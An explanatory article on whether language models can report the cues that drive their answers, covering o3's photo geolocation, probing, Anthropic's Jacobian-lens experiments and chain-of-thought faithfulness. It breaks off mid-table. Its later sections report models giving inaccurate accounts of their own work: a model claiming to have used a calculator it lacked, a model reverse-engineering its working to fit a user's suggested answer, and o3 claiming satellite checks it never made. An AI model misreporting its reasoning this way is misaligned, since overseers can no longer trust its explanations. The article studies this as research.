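# Whether Language Models Can Put into Words the Cues They Use in Perception and Reasoning

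## What it means for a model to use a cue and to report it

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many models also accept images. When a model answers a question about a passage or a picture, only some details of the input affect the answer. A cue is a detail that can affect the answer, such as a word in the question, a hint in the prompt, or the colour of the soil in a photograph. Models readily give reasons for their answers, and researchers are increasingly studying whether the cues in those reasons are the ones that produced the answers.

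Guessing where someone took a photograph is a convenient case. Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* reports that in April 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave a picture of a beach to o3, a model OpenAI had released that month. The model named the exact place, Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. Its explanation cited tan sand, medium surf, a sparse foredune (the low ridge of sand nearest the sea), an American-style kite and the overcast sky of a Californian winter, though it described the sand as matching "many California state-park beaches".

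Readers found this explanation inadequate. Some suggested that o3 had read location data in the image file, remembered where Piper lived from earlier conversations, or traced her internet address. The suspicion about memory was reasonable, because Willison had to switch off ChatGPT's memory features to stop o3 from drawing on past chats (*Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, 2025). But Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, got some equally startling answers from his own old photographs after stripping out the location data, and concluded that the skill was real. His test doesn't settle whether o3 used sand, surf and sky as cues.

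Several weak cues can together narrow down a location considerably. If five independent cues each ruled out four beaches in five, together they would leave one beach in 3,125. But sand, surf and cloud vary together along a coast, so they must rule out fewer beaches than independent cues would. "Tan sand" may also be a rough label for a specific shade and grain that the model can recognize but English has no word for. The model would then have named the right cue, but a reader could not repeat the inference from its explanation.

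o3 may also have been helped by a learned expectation about how often people photograph a place, which the reasons quoted from it do not include. This expectation is strictly not a detail of the picture, but it could lead o3 to choose one beach over similar ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, a reader who had tried ten photographs reported that o3 did best at tourist destinations, and Alexander noted that Piper's beach is one.

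Piper built up a long prompt that told o3 to list its raw observations, sort them by type and try to disprove its leading guess. According to Goedecke, in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, she extended it by asking o3, after each mistake, how it could have avoided the error. Goedecke ran o3 on 200 photographs with and without the prompt. The median error was 83 km with a plain request and 102 km with the long prompt, while the number of guesses within 25 km was almost the same (58 and 59). If o3's accounts of its mistakes had identified what went wrong, instructions based on them should have helped. But the accounts may have been accurate and merely hard to act on, so the result is only weak evidence against them.

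### From photograph to answer to explanation

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or part of a word. It produces each new token by running the input through the whole network once, which is called a forward pass. It then adds that token to the text and runs again.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as a stack of layers around a shared channel. At every token position the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which every layer reads from and adds to. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. An attention step brings in information from other positions, and then a second component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms what it finds at each position and often supplies facts learned in training. Write h₀ for the vector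 that enters the first layer, and aₖ and mₖ for what the attention step and the MLP of layer k add. Leaving aside some rescaling, the vector after n layers is

hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

The next token depends on the final sum, and a cue affects the answer by changing some of the terms in that sum. The network can compute the sum without recording in words which cue changed which term.

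A vision-language model adds an image encoder to a language model. The encoder is a network that turns a picture into vectors, which the language model processes along with the text. The language model therefore receives the colour of the sand as numbers, and may or may not later describe it in English.

Models such as o3 also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning they produce as tokens before the answer and then read back as input. Ronacher, a programmer, stresses that reasoning traces "really are just text", which special markers separate from the final answer. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) describes o3 as producing a long internal chain of thought in which it can crop, rotate and enlarge the picture. Users tended to see only a cleaned-up summary, as the Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) complained, so people who tried to judge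 o3's reasoning from the chat window often hadn't seen the full chain of thought.

A post-hoc explanation is one the model gives after it has answered. The model generates it in new forward passes, with both the photograph and the answer "Marina State Beach" in its context. Through attention, these passes can also use vectors from the earlier computation, so the explanation may reflect how the model reached the answer. But it doesn't have to, since a second model that had never guessed the location could take the photograph and the answer and write a plausible explanation of why they match.

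### Information that is present, used or stated

Three claims about a cue need different kinds of evidence: that the network contains the information, that the answer depends on it, and that the model has reported this dependence. People often treat them as one claim.

To find out whether information is present, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict some property from the model's internal vectors. Probes have recovered the grammatical structure of sentences, and even the correct answer when the model gave a false one. But *What do your logits know?* (2026) cautions that a successful probe shows only that the information is available. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene on it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) set out an early way to do this, which is to remove a property from the internal vectors and measure how the model's performance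 on its main task changes. If performance doesn't drop, the model was not relying on that property, even if a probe could easily detect it.

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, found a clear gap between the information a probe can read from a model's layers and the answer the model gives. They paired ordinary pictures with edited ones, such as a normal ostrich and an ostrich with three legs, and asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to count. Across 197 pairs, it counted correctly for 138 of the ordinary pictures and 6 of the edited ones, where it usually repeated the familiar number. Yet in half of the cases where the model gave the familiar count, a probe at some middle layer put more than 50% probability on the true one.

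Zhou and colleagues then ran the model on the ordinary picture and, at one layer at a time, swapped in the vector from the edited picture. Swaps in the middle layers barely moved the answer towards the edited count. The effect more than tripled at layer 27, late in the network, almost entirely through that layer's attention step. They swapped only the vector at the last position of the prompt, so later layers may have read the leg count from the image again. Even so, the readable copy in the middle layers had little effect on the answer. The causal test covered one small model, and larger ones may use more of the visual information they encode.

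A model verbalises a cue when it states the cue in its output, either in the reasoning before an answer or in an explanation after it. Much of what a network computes may never be in a form it can verbalise. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) estimates that less than a tenth of the internal activity of its Claude models is readily reportable. A model uses a cue implicitly when the cue changes its answer but the model does not state the cue.

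The table lists the possible cases, with invented examples. The last column gives the likely result of a counterfactual edit, which changes one cue and leaves the rest of the input unchanged.

| Case | Invented example | If someone edits the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Used and stated | The model answers "Portugal" and cites a shop sign in Portuguese. | With the sign painted out, the answer becomes "Spain". |
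| Used and unstated | The model answers "Kenya" and cites red soil. What settled it was a piece of the camera car at the edge of the frame. | With the car cropped away, the answer becomes "Uganda". |
| Stated and unused | The model answers "Japan" and cites a cloudy sky. | Under a blue sky the answer is still "Japan". |
| Stated but not in the input | The model answers "Britain" and cites a yellow number plate. The photograph shows no vehicle. | There is nothing to edit. |

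An answer can stay the same after a cue is removed even if the model had used that cue, because the other cues were enough. One unchanged answer therefore does not prove that the model ignored the cue. A single explanation can also fit several rows. For example, o3 may have used the sand and reported it, mentioned the surf without using it, and used the beach's popularity without mentioning it. The last row describes a real habit, since Piper's prompt warned o3 that it tended to imagine it had checked satellite pictures when it had looked at none.

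### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers judge explanations by their plausibility and their faithfulness, which are easy to confuse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the standard definitions. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that led the model to its answer. For cues, an explanation is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that caused the answer.

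An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Suppose engineers attach a text generator to a classifier and train the generator on explanations that people wrote. It will learn to give sensible-sounding reasons for the classifier's decisions, but nothing in that training makes those reasons match what the classifier did. The paper describes a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst outcome when there are legal consequences, since a reader has no reason to look further. Faithful but implausible explanations get less attention. A model that reported "the lower left corner has the texture I associate with this coast" might describe the cue it used exactly right and still persuade nobody.

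A correct answer with a convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model used the cues it reports. Correctness depends on whether the answer matches the world, and plausibility depends on how the explanation strikes the reader, not on the computation behind either. In the beach example, o3 would probably mention sand and surf whether or not it relied on them, because people mention them when explaining how they recognised a beach, and models learn to write from human text. Reading the explanation should therefore hardly change anyone's opinion about which cues o3 used. It is also no evidence that o3 invented the explanation, since a competent guesser could sensibly use sand and surf.

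Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define because nobody can observe the decision process directly. Researchers instead rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that conclusions from these proxies can vary across tasks and models, and treats how to validate the proxies as an open problem.

### The human precedent

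Psychologists met the same difficulty with people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in this situation judge which causes would be plausible instead of remembering how they decided. The knit or sheerness of a stocking is a plausible reason to like it.

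If the theory is right, an outsider with the same common sense should be able to identify what influenced a judgement as well as the person who made it. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, participants read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five facts, rated her on four qualities, and said how each fact had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed at the influences from a one-line description. Their guesses correlated with the participants' reports at between 0.77 and 0.99. On ratings of intelligence, where everyone knows which facts should count, participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects and the outsiders' guesses 0.98. On the other three qualities, participants' reports were not accurate at all. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only when it is more accurate than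 an outside observer's guess could have been. Researchers can apply the same standard to a model.

They acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then say how much weight they had given each attribute. Stated weights matched the weights inferred from the choices well, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. The choosers also reported their weights more accurately than observers who had seen every choice could estimate them. A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025),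 objects that the stocking study asked about the causes of a decision, when the proper object of introspection is the deciding itself. That may defend introspection, but it helps little in finding out which cue changed an answer, because that is a question about causes.

Judging photographs is closer to the cases in this evidence where people report their cues poorly. The study by Morris and colleagues used an explicit list of attributes, whereas Nisbett and Wilson thought it absurd even to ask people how far converging lines had guided their judgement of depth. Even Trevor Rainbolt, a champion of the location-guessing game GeoGuessr, said he could "never explain" one of his successes with an almost featureless picture.

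The comparison supports only the limited conclusion that fluent reasons can come from general knowledge about what usually causes what, without access to the particular case, and that such reasons will often be right when the true cause is obvious. It does not show that models also confabulate, or that they would do so by the same mechanism. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, see a structural parallel, in that listeners in both cases treat words that accompany a process as a report on it. Models also learn from human self-descriptions, so a human-sounding report may be imitation. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) examines two apparent self-reports, judges one to be mimicry of this kind, and accepts the other as introspection in a thin sense that implies nothing about consciousness.

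The shoppers in the stocking study could not repeat their choice with the stockings rearranged and no memory of the first trial. With a model, an experimenter can ask the same question a thousand times, change one cue, and compare what changed the answer with what the model wrote.

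## What makes information inside a forward pass reportable

Experimenters can also change a model's internal vectors during a forward pass to find out which information in them the model can report. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They found that a small part of each vector, which they call the J-space, largely controls what the model reports, and that the model also uses information that isn't in the J-space.

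### The Jacobian lens

A direction in a vector is a fixed pattern across its numbers, and networks often represent a concept by how strongly a vector contains a certain pattern. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later in the text. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is an average of derivatives:

J(ℓ) = E [ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ], with t′ ≥ t

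Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h(final, t′) is the residual stream at the end of the network, at the same position or a later one. The derivative is a table called a Jacobian matrix, with an entry for each pairing of a number in h(ℓ, t) with a number in h(final, t′). Each entry gives how much the second number shifts relative to a very slight increase in the first. E is the average over the positions t and t′ and over a thousand prompts that resemble the model's training text, which leaves one matrix for each layer. For Sonnet 4.5 the researchers stopped one layer short of the end because the last layer sometimes added noise.

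The averaging separates what a model could say from what it happens to be saying. In a single prompt, a direction may raise the chance of the word "Paris" for reasons specific to that prompt. Over a thousand prompts, such effects mostly cancel out, leaving the direction's general tendency to make the model say "Paris".

To read a vector h from layer ℓ, the researchers compute

lens(h) = softmax( W · norm( J(ℓ) · h ) )

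Multiplying by J(ℓ) translates the vector into the final layer's format. The norm step rescales it, and W, the matrix the model uses to choose its next token, scores every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, giving a ranked list of words that the vector inclines the model to say. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J(ℓ), which assumes that the middle layers already use the final layer's format. It works well in late layers but gives mostly noise in earlier ones.

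Together, W and J(ℓ) give each token a direction, so "Spanish" has one and "forty" has another. There are more tokens than numbers in a vector, so enough of these directions could add up to any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit J-space to combinations of a few token directions, usually no more than 25, each with a positive weight. They split a vector into the nearest such combination, which is its J-space part, and a remainder. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, which is roughly its share of the vector's squared length.

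In about the first third of the network, the lens shows nothing readable, and in the last few layers it mostly shows the token the model is about to write. In the layers between, it often shows words that are in neither the input nor the output. For instance, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" when Sonnet 4.5 counted to five.

### Swapping and removing a concept

When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". But as Anthropic points out in its summary of the work, the J-space might only be a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. The researchers tested this by swapping. They measured how much of the "Soccer" direction and of the "Rugby" direction the vector contained, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the vector alone:

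h(new) = h + V · ( σ(c) − c )

V holds the two directions, c holds the amount of each, and σ swaps the amounts. For example, a hypothetical vector with five units of "Soccer" and one of "Rugby" would have one unit of "Soccer" and five of "Rugby" after the swap. After the actual swap, the model said that it had thought of rugby.

Ablating a concept means setting the activation's component along the concept's direction to zero, so later layers can no longer read the concept from that direction. The researchers can ablate one concept, or the ten strongest lens directions at every position.

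### Which part of a concept controls the report

The "Rugby" result is not very surprising, because the researchers built the lens to find directions that affect what the model says. A model could also encode rugby in other directions that would change its report just as well. To check, Gurnee and colleagues derived concept vectors without the lens, by recording Sonnet 4.5's residual stream just before it answered "Tell me about" a concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space part, made from 16 lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part typically carried only 6–7% of the variance.

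They repeated the experiment in which the model thinks of an item and names it, this time swapping along either the J-space part or the remainder, at equal strength. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped along the J-space part, and in 5% when they swapped along the remainder. The remainder's effect also seems to have passed through the J-space, because it fell to zero when they held the relevant lens directions at their original values, which kept later layers from writing the concept back in. They got a similar result when they injected concepts and asked the model to detect them.

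To compare the two parts at equal strength, the researchers had to enlarge the smaller one relative to the remainder, since a part with 6–7% of the variance has only about a quarter of the vector's length. The 59% therefore shows which directions affect the report, not how much each part contributes at its natural strength. The lens also biases the comparison somewhat, because the remainder is what is left after removing directions chosen for their effect on words. Still, about 93% of the variance between concepts in these vectors was of almost no use for naming them.

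This may be one reason a probe, which can read any part of a vector, can find information that a model fails to report, as with the miscounted ostrich legs in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. Gurnee and colleagues did not study that model, so the explanation is untested there.

### Cues in use but not in reportable form

Two experiments gave Sonnet 4.5 tasks that all depended on the same fact about a text, but that used the fact in different ways.

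The first experiment used eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage changed language partway through. The researchers swapped the language for another in the J-space at the question's tokens.

The second experiment used eleven passages broken into lines of a regular width. To continue such a passage in the same layout, a model must track how many characters a line holds. Other versions of the task asked for the number of characters or the first letter of that number when spelled out. Here the swap exchanged every count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties.

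The table gives the results for one passage from each experiment.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway | Yes | Yes |
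| Give the number of characters in the line | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue the passage with line breaks | Breaks at about the right width | The same breaks |

Across the eight language passages, the model's answers matched the swapped-in language on essentially every trial when it had to name the language or reason from it, but the swap had little effect when it had to continue the passage or detect a change of language. After the same edit, the model would continue a Spanish passage in Spanish but answer "French" when asked what the language was. The researchers had edited only the question, so the model could still read the passage's Spanish words in both cases. The tasks must therefore have drawn on different information about the language.

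The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all the tasks, including those that the swap did not affect. So a cue can be present in reportable form while the model uses another copy of it for the task. If the model continued a Spanish passage and then said it was writing Spanish, it would be right, but the reportable copy would not be what had kept it writing Spanish.

For line width, the J-space held no number while the model continued the text. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions in the example passage. They appeared at even more positions when the model had to give the first letter, although it never wrote a number. The unchanged line breaks in the last row of the table prove little by themselves, because without a number in the J-space there was almost nothing to swap. The absence of the number is the important finding, because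 the model had the information, as its correct line breaks show, and the lens could evidently detect counts in the same passage when the task changed.

The samples are small, but the differences between tasks were nearly all-or-nothing. The edits were less exact than they may appear in the table. A swap from the forties to the sixties should have changed 46 to 66, but the model said 65, so the edit moved the count into the right range without setting its exact value.

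Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern with grammar. Before the same passage, they asked the model either to predict the next word or to name a property of that word. In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked to predict it, the model chose "unacceptable", and "adjective" appeared nowhere in the lens. When asked for its part of speech, the model answered correctly, and words for "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions in the passage. In another passage, "past" was absent from the lens when the model continued the text in the past tense, but appeared when the model was asked when the events took place. The results were similar for four other properties, including British spelling and tone.

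In a separate test, the researchers removed the J-space part from their probes. Past-tense sentences moved a tense probe by about six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. The tense was therefore clearly encoded, but not in a form that made the model likely to name it.

A model can therefore use a cue while the cue is in a form it can't report. If the colour of the soil changes its guess about where a photograph was taken, the model might leave soil out of its reasons because nothing in its J-space corresponds to soil, not because it judged the soil unimportant. Asking about a cue may also put it into a reportable form, so an open question such as "why did you say Kenya?" could miss a cue that a direct question about the ground would reveal.

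### A report of the earlier use or a new computation

Each question in these experiments had its own run, so the model never had to explain something it had just done. For example, it gave the count of 46 in one run and broke the lines in another. In the grammar test, the question also came before the passage, so the model could work out the property while reading.

Asking a language model for a reason after it has answered does not change the vectors at earlier tokens. If the line width was not in the J-space while the model was writing, the question cannot put it there retroactively. When the model processes the question, it can only read what the earlier positions contain and compute something from that. It might convert the information that set its line breaks into a number, or it might count the characters again, and it could answer "46" in either case.

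Gurnee and colleagues write that the same information is available to the model and used in all these tasks, but they did not trace the reported count back to the representation that sets the line breaks. A direct test would be to alter that representation and check whether the reported count changed along with the breaks. If only the breaks changed, the model would be computing the count anew for its report.

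Anyone can count the characters in a line, so a correct count does not meet Nisbett and Wilson's standard, which requires a report to be more accurate than an outside observer's.

An instruction can also make a concept ready for report while the rest of the model's vectors still represent the input as it is. In another experiment, the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, or that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense. They tested four properties, with 24 texts for each. The instruction typically raised the name of the imagined property in the lens by several standard deviations. Probes for the property itself, again with the J-space part removed, stayed within about one standard deviation of their usual level, whereas texts that really had the property moved them by three to six.

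In tests where the model copied an unrelated sentence, naming a concept in the prompt put it into the J-space almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. So asking a model "did the red soil affect your guess?" may put "soil" into the J-space whether or not the soil affected the guess, and a "yes" could simply reflect the question.

The J-space can also contain a result without the steps that led to it. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the models' lenses showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. Swapping 21 or 42 for another number changed Sonnet 4.5's answer accordingly. But swapping the directions for 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, which suggests that the first addition took place outside the J-space. If so, the model might be able to report that it had reached 21, but not how it got there.

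The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, connect this kind of gap with human self-explanation. They helped develop the theory that inspired the research. According to this theory, the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once through a shared "global workspace", and people can report only what enters it. They mention earlier work by the Anthropic group in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually did so. They think the J-space seems to have a similar limit, but say the evidence is not yet sufficient.

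A model can also form the word it reports late in the forward pass. Gurnee and colleagues used 63 prompts that implied a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre for France. Removing the "France" direction from the earlier J-space layers hardly affected how well the model named the country when asked, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name a different country. Removing the direction from the later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. Naming a concept thus seems to require only its representation in the later layers, so a correct name is poor evidence of how the model used the concept earlier.

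### Intermediate steps in reasoning

Models use the J-space for reasoning as well as for reports. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must identify the animal and then retrieve its number of legs. Neither the prompt nor the answer contains "spider", but the lens showed it. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one such unstated step, swapping that step for another produced the matching answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

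One objection is that the "spider" direction may contain some of the number 8, in which case swapping it would change the answer directly. The researchers compared swapping the intermediate step with swapping the answer at different depths in the network. Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

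Gurnee and colleagues also repeated their comparison of the J-space with the rest of the vector on 90 questions. They built a probe for each unstated step from prompts that implied it in various ways, then split the probe into its J-space part, which had roughly 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer to the intended one in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers held the step's J-space directions at their original values, so that the concept could not re-enter the J-space, the 28% fell to 6%. The remainder therefore seems to have worked mostly by putting the concept back into the J-space at a later layer.

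These results are stronger evidence for the J-space's importance than the reporting experiments are. The researchers chose lens directions for their general effect on what the model says, which did not guarantee that later layers would also use them to look up how many legs an ant has.

They also suggest which cues a model is more likely to be able to report. Suppose a model recognises the language on a shop sign as Portuguese and then infers that the shop is in Portugal. "Portuguese" is an intermediate step like "spider", so it would probably be in the J-space. A learned association between the general look of a street and a country might not need such a step.

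The effects of removing the J-space's strongest contents fit this division. Sonnet 4.5 could still judge sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before. With the heaviest removal, its accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell to nearly zero, and its summaries and translations became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on maths problems fell less when it could write out its working. It is unknown whether guessing a photograph's location is more like classification or more like the spider question, and the answer may vary between photographs.

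### What the lens misses, and how far it covers images

The lens has one direction for each token, so it can only identify concepts that have their own token. "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot" and "blackmail" as "black". A variant built from about 12,700 whole words partly solved this. It worked on longer words but sometimes showed the answer instead of the steps before it.

A cue with no name, such as the exact look of the sand at Marina State Beach, is a harder case because the lens would have no single direction for it. The model might be unable to report such a cue, or it might be able to report it through several words that the lens shows separately. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the J-space is made of words because these models produce only words, and they predict that the J-space of models that also generate images could have a visual part.

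The lens is an approximation even for ordinary words. In one experiment, the researchers swapped a concept such as France for another and asked the model for several facts about it. If the model uses one shared representation of the country, the same swap should change its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps between numbers failed in all 48. Either the model does the arithmetic in these trials outside the J-space, or the lens directions for small numbers don't match the ones it uses. At some positions, the lens also lists words that the researchers can't make sense of. The model may therefore be able to report a cue that the lens doesn't show.

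The J-space also holds few unrelated things at once. When Sonnet 4.5 read long lists of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the lens at any one position, even with all the middle layers combined. Many more appeared when the words came from a single category, apparently because the model represented the category as a whole. A photograph can contain dozens of weak, unrelated cues. If images work the same way, many of these cues could contribute to a guess without all being available to report at once. But attention can retrieve information from earlier positions, so the model may eventually be able to mention more cues than the J-space holds at one position.

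The line-width and language results come entirely from text, and the face that Claude recognises in one example is a drawing made of typed characters. None of these experiments used photographs. Gurnee and colleagues mention that other researchers have used similar lenses to decode image patches in vision-language models, which makes an extension to photographs plausible.

Dehaene and Naccache propose showing a model the same picture at gradually increasing contrast. If the J-space works like the human workspace, a concept should appear in it suddenly once the contrast passes some threshold, while activity in earlier layers rises smoothly.

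Gurnee and colleagues later tested a version of this in text. They blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and placed the blend in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the model's vectors followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they were close to those for one country or the other. This shift occurred both in the J-space and in the rest of the vector, though it was somewhat earlier and sharper in the J-space. If a model resolves unclear details in photographs in the same way, it could describe a blurred sign as if it were clear, even though its early layers had represented the ambiguity.

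### Outside commentary and replication

Anthropic studied its own models with its own method, and outsiders cannot inspect Claude's internal vectors. It did release the code and a demonstration on models whose internals are public. It also invited comments from outside researchers and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one of these, Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They exchanged drafts with the Anthropic team over several weeks, which led to some of the paper's experiments, so their opinion is informed but isn't an independent check. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and the findings about reports do not depend on the answer.

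Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study consciousness and moral status in AI, accept in their commentary that some of the models' representations are specially available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a single system. Different kinds of information might become reportable through separate mechanisms, and the lens would group them anyway because it selects anything that tends to affect later words. If there are several mechanisms, findings about how a model reports the language of a passage may not apply to how it reports the colour of a road sign. The commentary also notes that the researchers cannot yet explain how information enters the J-space.

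The best outside evidence comes from Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability research at Google DeepMind. In the same collection, he reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another developer, so the J-space is probably not unique to Claude. He finds the evidence for a shared store of intermediate steps compelling, but doubts that all the finer details will carry over to other models.

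The Qwen replication also raised the possibility that models answer some two-step questions in one step. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general sense of "Frenchness" with the idea of a capital city and arrive at Paris without first identifying France. If so, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well at the same depth. In Claude, swapping the intermediate step worked better in the middle layers, which counts against this explanation. In some of the Qwen prompts, the two swaps were about equally effective, so the model may not have used a separate intermediate step for those prompts.

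Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and to show others that are not there, and thinks these errors matter more when researchers edit a vector than when they only read it. Removing a lens direction may remove only part of a concept and disturb something else, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the model did not use the concept. This is less of a problem for the language experiment, because the same swap that left the Spanish continuation unchanged made the model call the passage French.

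## How reasoning written in tokens relates to the computation behind it

A model that writes a chain of thought runs one forward pass for every token, and each pass can use the tokens that earlier passes produced. Some of this text lets the model do computation that would not fit into a single pass. Other text only justifies an answer that the model had already reached, and a reader may not be able to tell the two kinds apart.

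### What a written step adds

Inside the network, results only move up through the layers. Attention in each layer can read the vectors at earlier positions, but only as computed by the layers below. Once a result reaches the top layer, no layers remain to process it further. But if the model writes the result as a token, that token enters the bottom layer on the next pass, and every layer can work on it again.

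Take a network with n layers that writes T tokens of reasoning before its answer. The longest possible chain of steps, each depending on the one before, grows from n layers to

n × (T + 1)

If a hypothetical network with 80 layers writes 100 tokens of reasoning before it answers, its computation can run through 8,080 layers in sequence instead of 80. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes the written text as working memory and argues that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps in a transformer must pass through this text.

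*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an Anthropic model adds 95, 86, 98, 42, 16, 63, 58 and 34. The model groups the numbers into pairs, writes the subtotals 181, 140, 79 and 92, and then writes the total, 492. The forward passes that produce the total can work from the four written subtotals instead of the eight original numbers.

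Extra passes alone did not help that model. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with a row of dots, accuracy did not rise on any of eight sets of questions, even when the row was as long as the longest chain of thought. This fits the argument about depth, because dots give a model more positions at which it could in principle compute in parallel, but they do not carry a result back to the first layer.

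In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space directions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's score on school-level maths problems fell less when it could write out its working than when it couldn't. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't need to hold intermediate results in the J-space if it writes them down.

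Their method favours this outcome to some extent. To avoid simply blocking the model's speech, they never removed a word that was among the ten most likely next tokens in a normal run. They would usually have left in place a subtotal that the model was about to write, but not one that it was holding silently. The comparison still supports the idea of text as working memory, because later passes could evidently continue from the written subtotals with a damaged J-space.

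A token holds much less information than a vector. If a model writes "tan sand", the text leaves out the exact shade. Later forward passes can still get the shade from the image, whose vectors stay in the context.

### Reasons written towards a settled answer

A model may have determined its answer before it writes the chain of thought leading to that answer. In that case, the chain of thought is a rationalisation.

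Models can write towards an ending they have already chosen. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model the line "The soldier marched into the night", and it completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the Jacobian lens already showed "fight". When they swapped "fight" for "light" in the model's vectors, the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned rhyme had also determined the word before it.

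*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a model doing something similar in arithmetic. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, by building a more readable substitute for its MLPs. The substitute is made of features, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. They traced how features raised or lowered one another in producing a token, then checked the main links by suppressing features in the real model.

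The researchers compared three pieces of written working with traces of the model's internal computation. In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the trace showed it computing the root of 64, as its text implied. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the trace showed no sign of a calculation. In the third, it had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to reach the new one.

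The next step multiplies the 0.8 by 5, so that value helps produce the answer, but the model chose it to fit the answer. Showing that an answer depends on a written step therefore doesn't show that the model arrived at the step in the way the text implies.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also found a mismatch in a task the model does well. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, it answered 95. It reached the sum by two parallel routes, one that estimates the sum's size and another that finds its last digit. The researchers first identified these routes in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*.

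| Stage | Route for the size | Route for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
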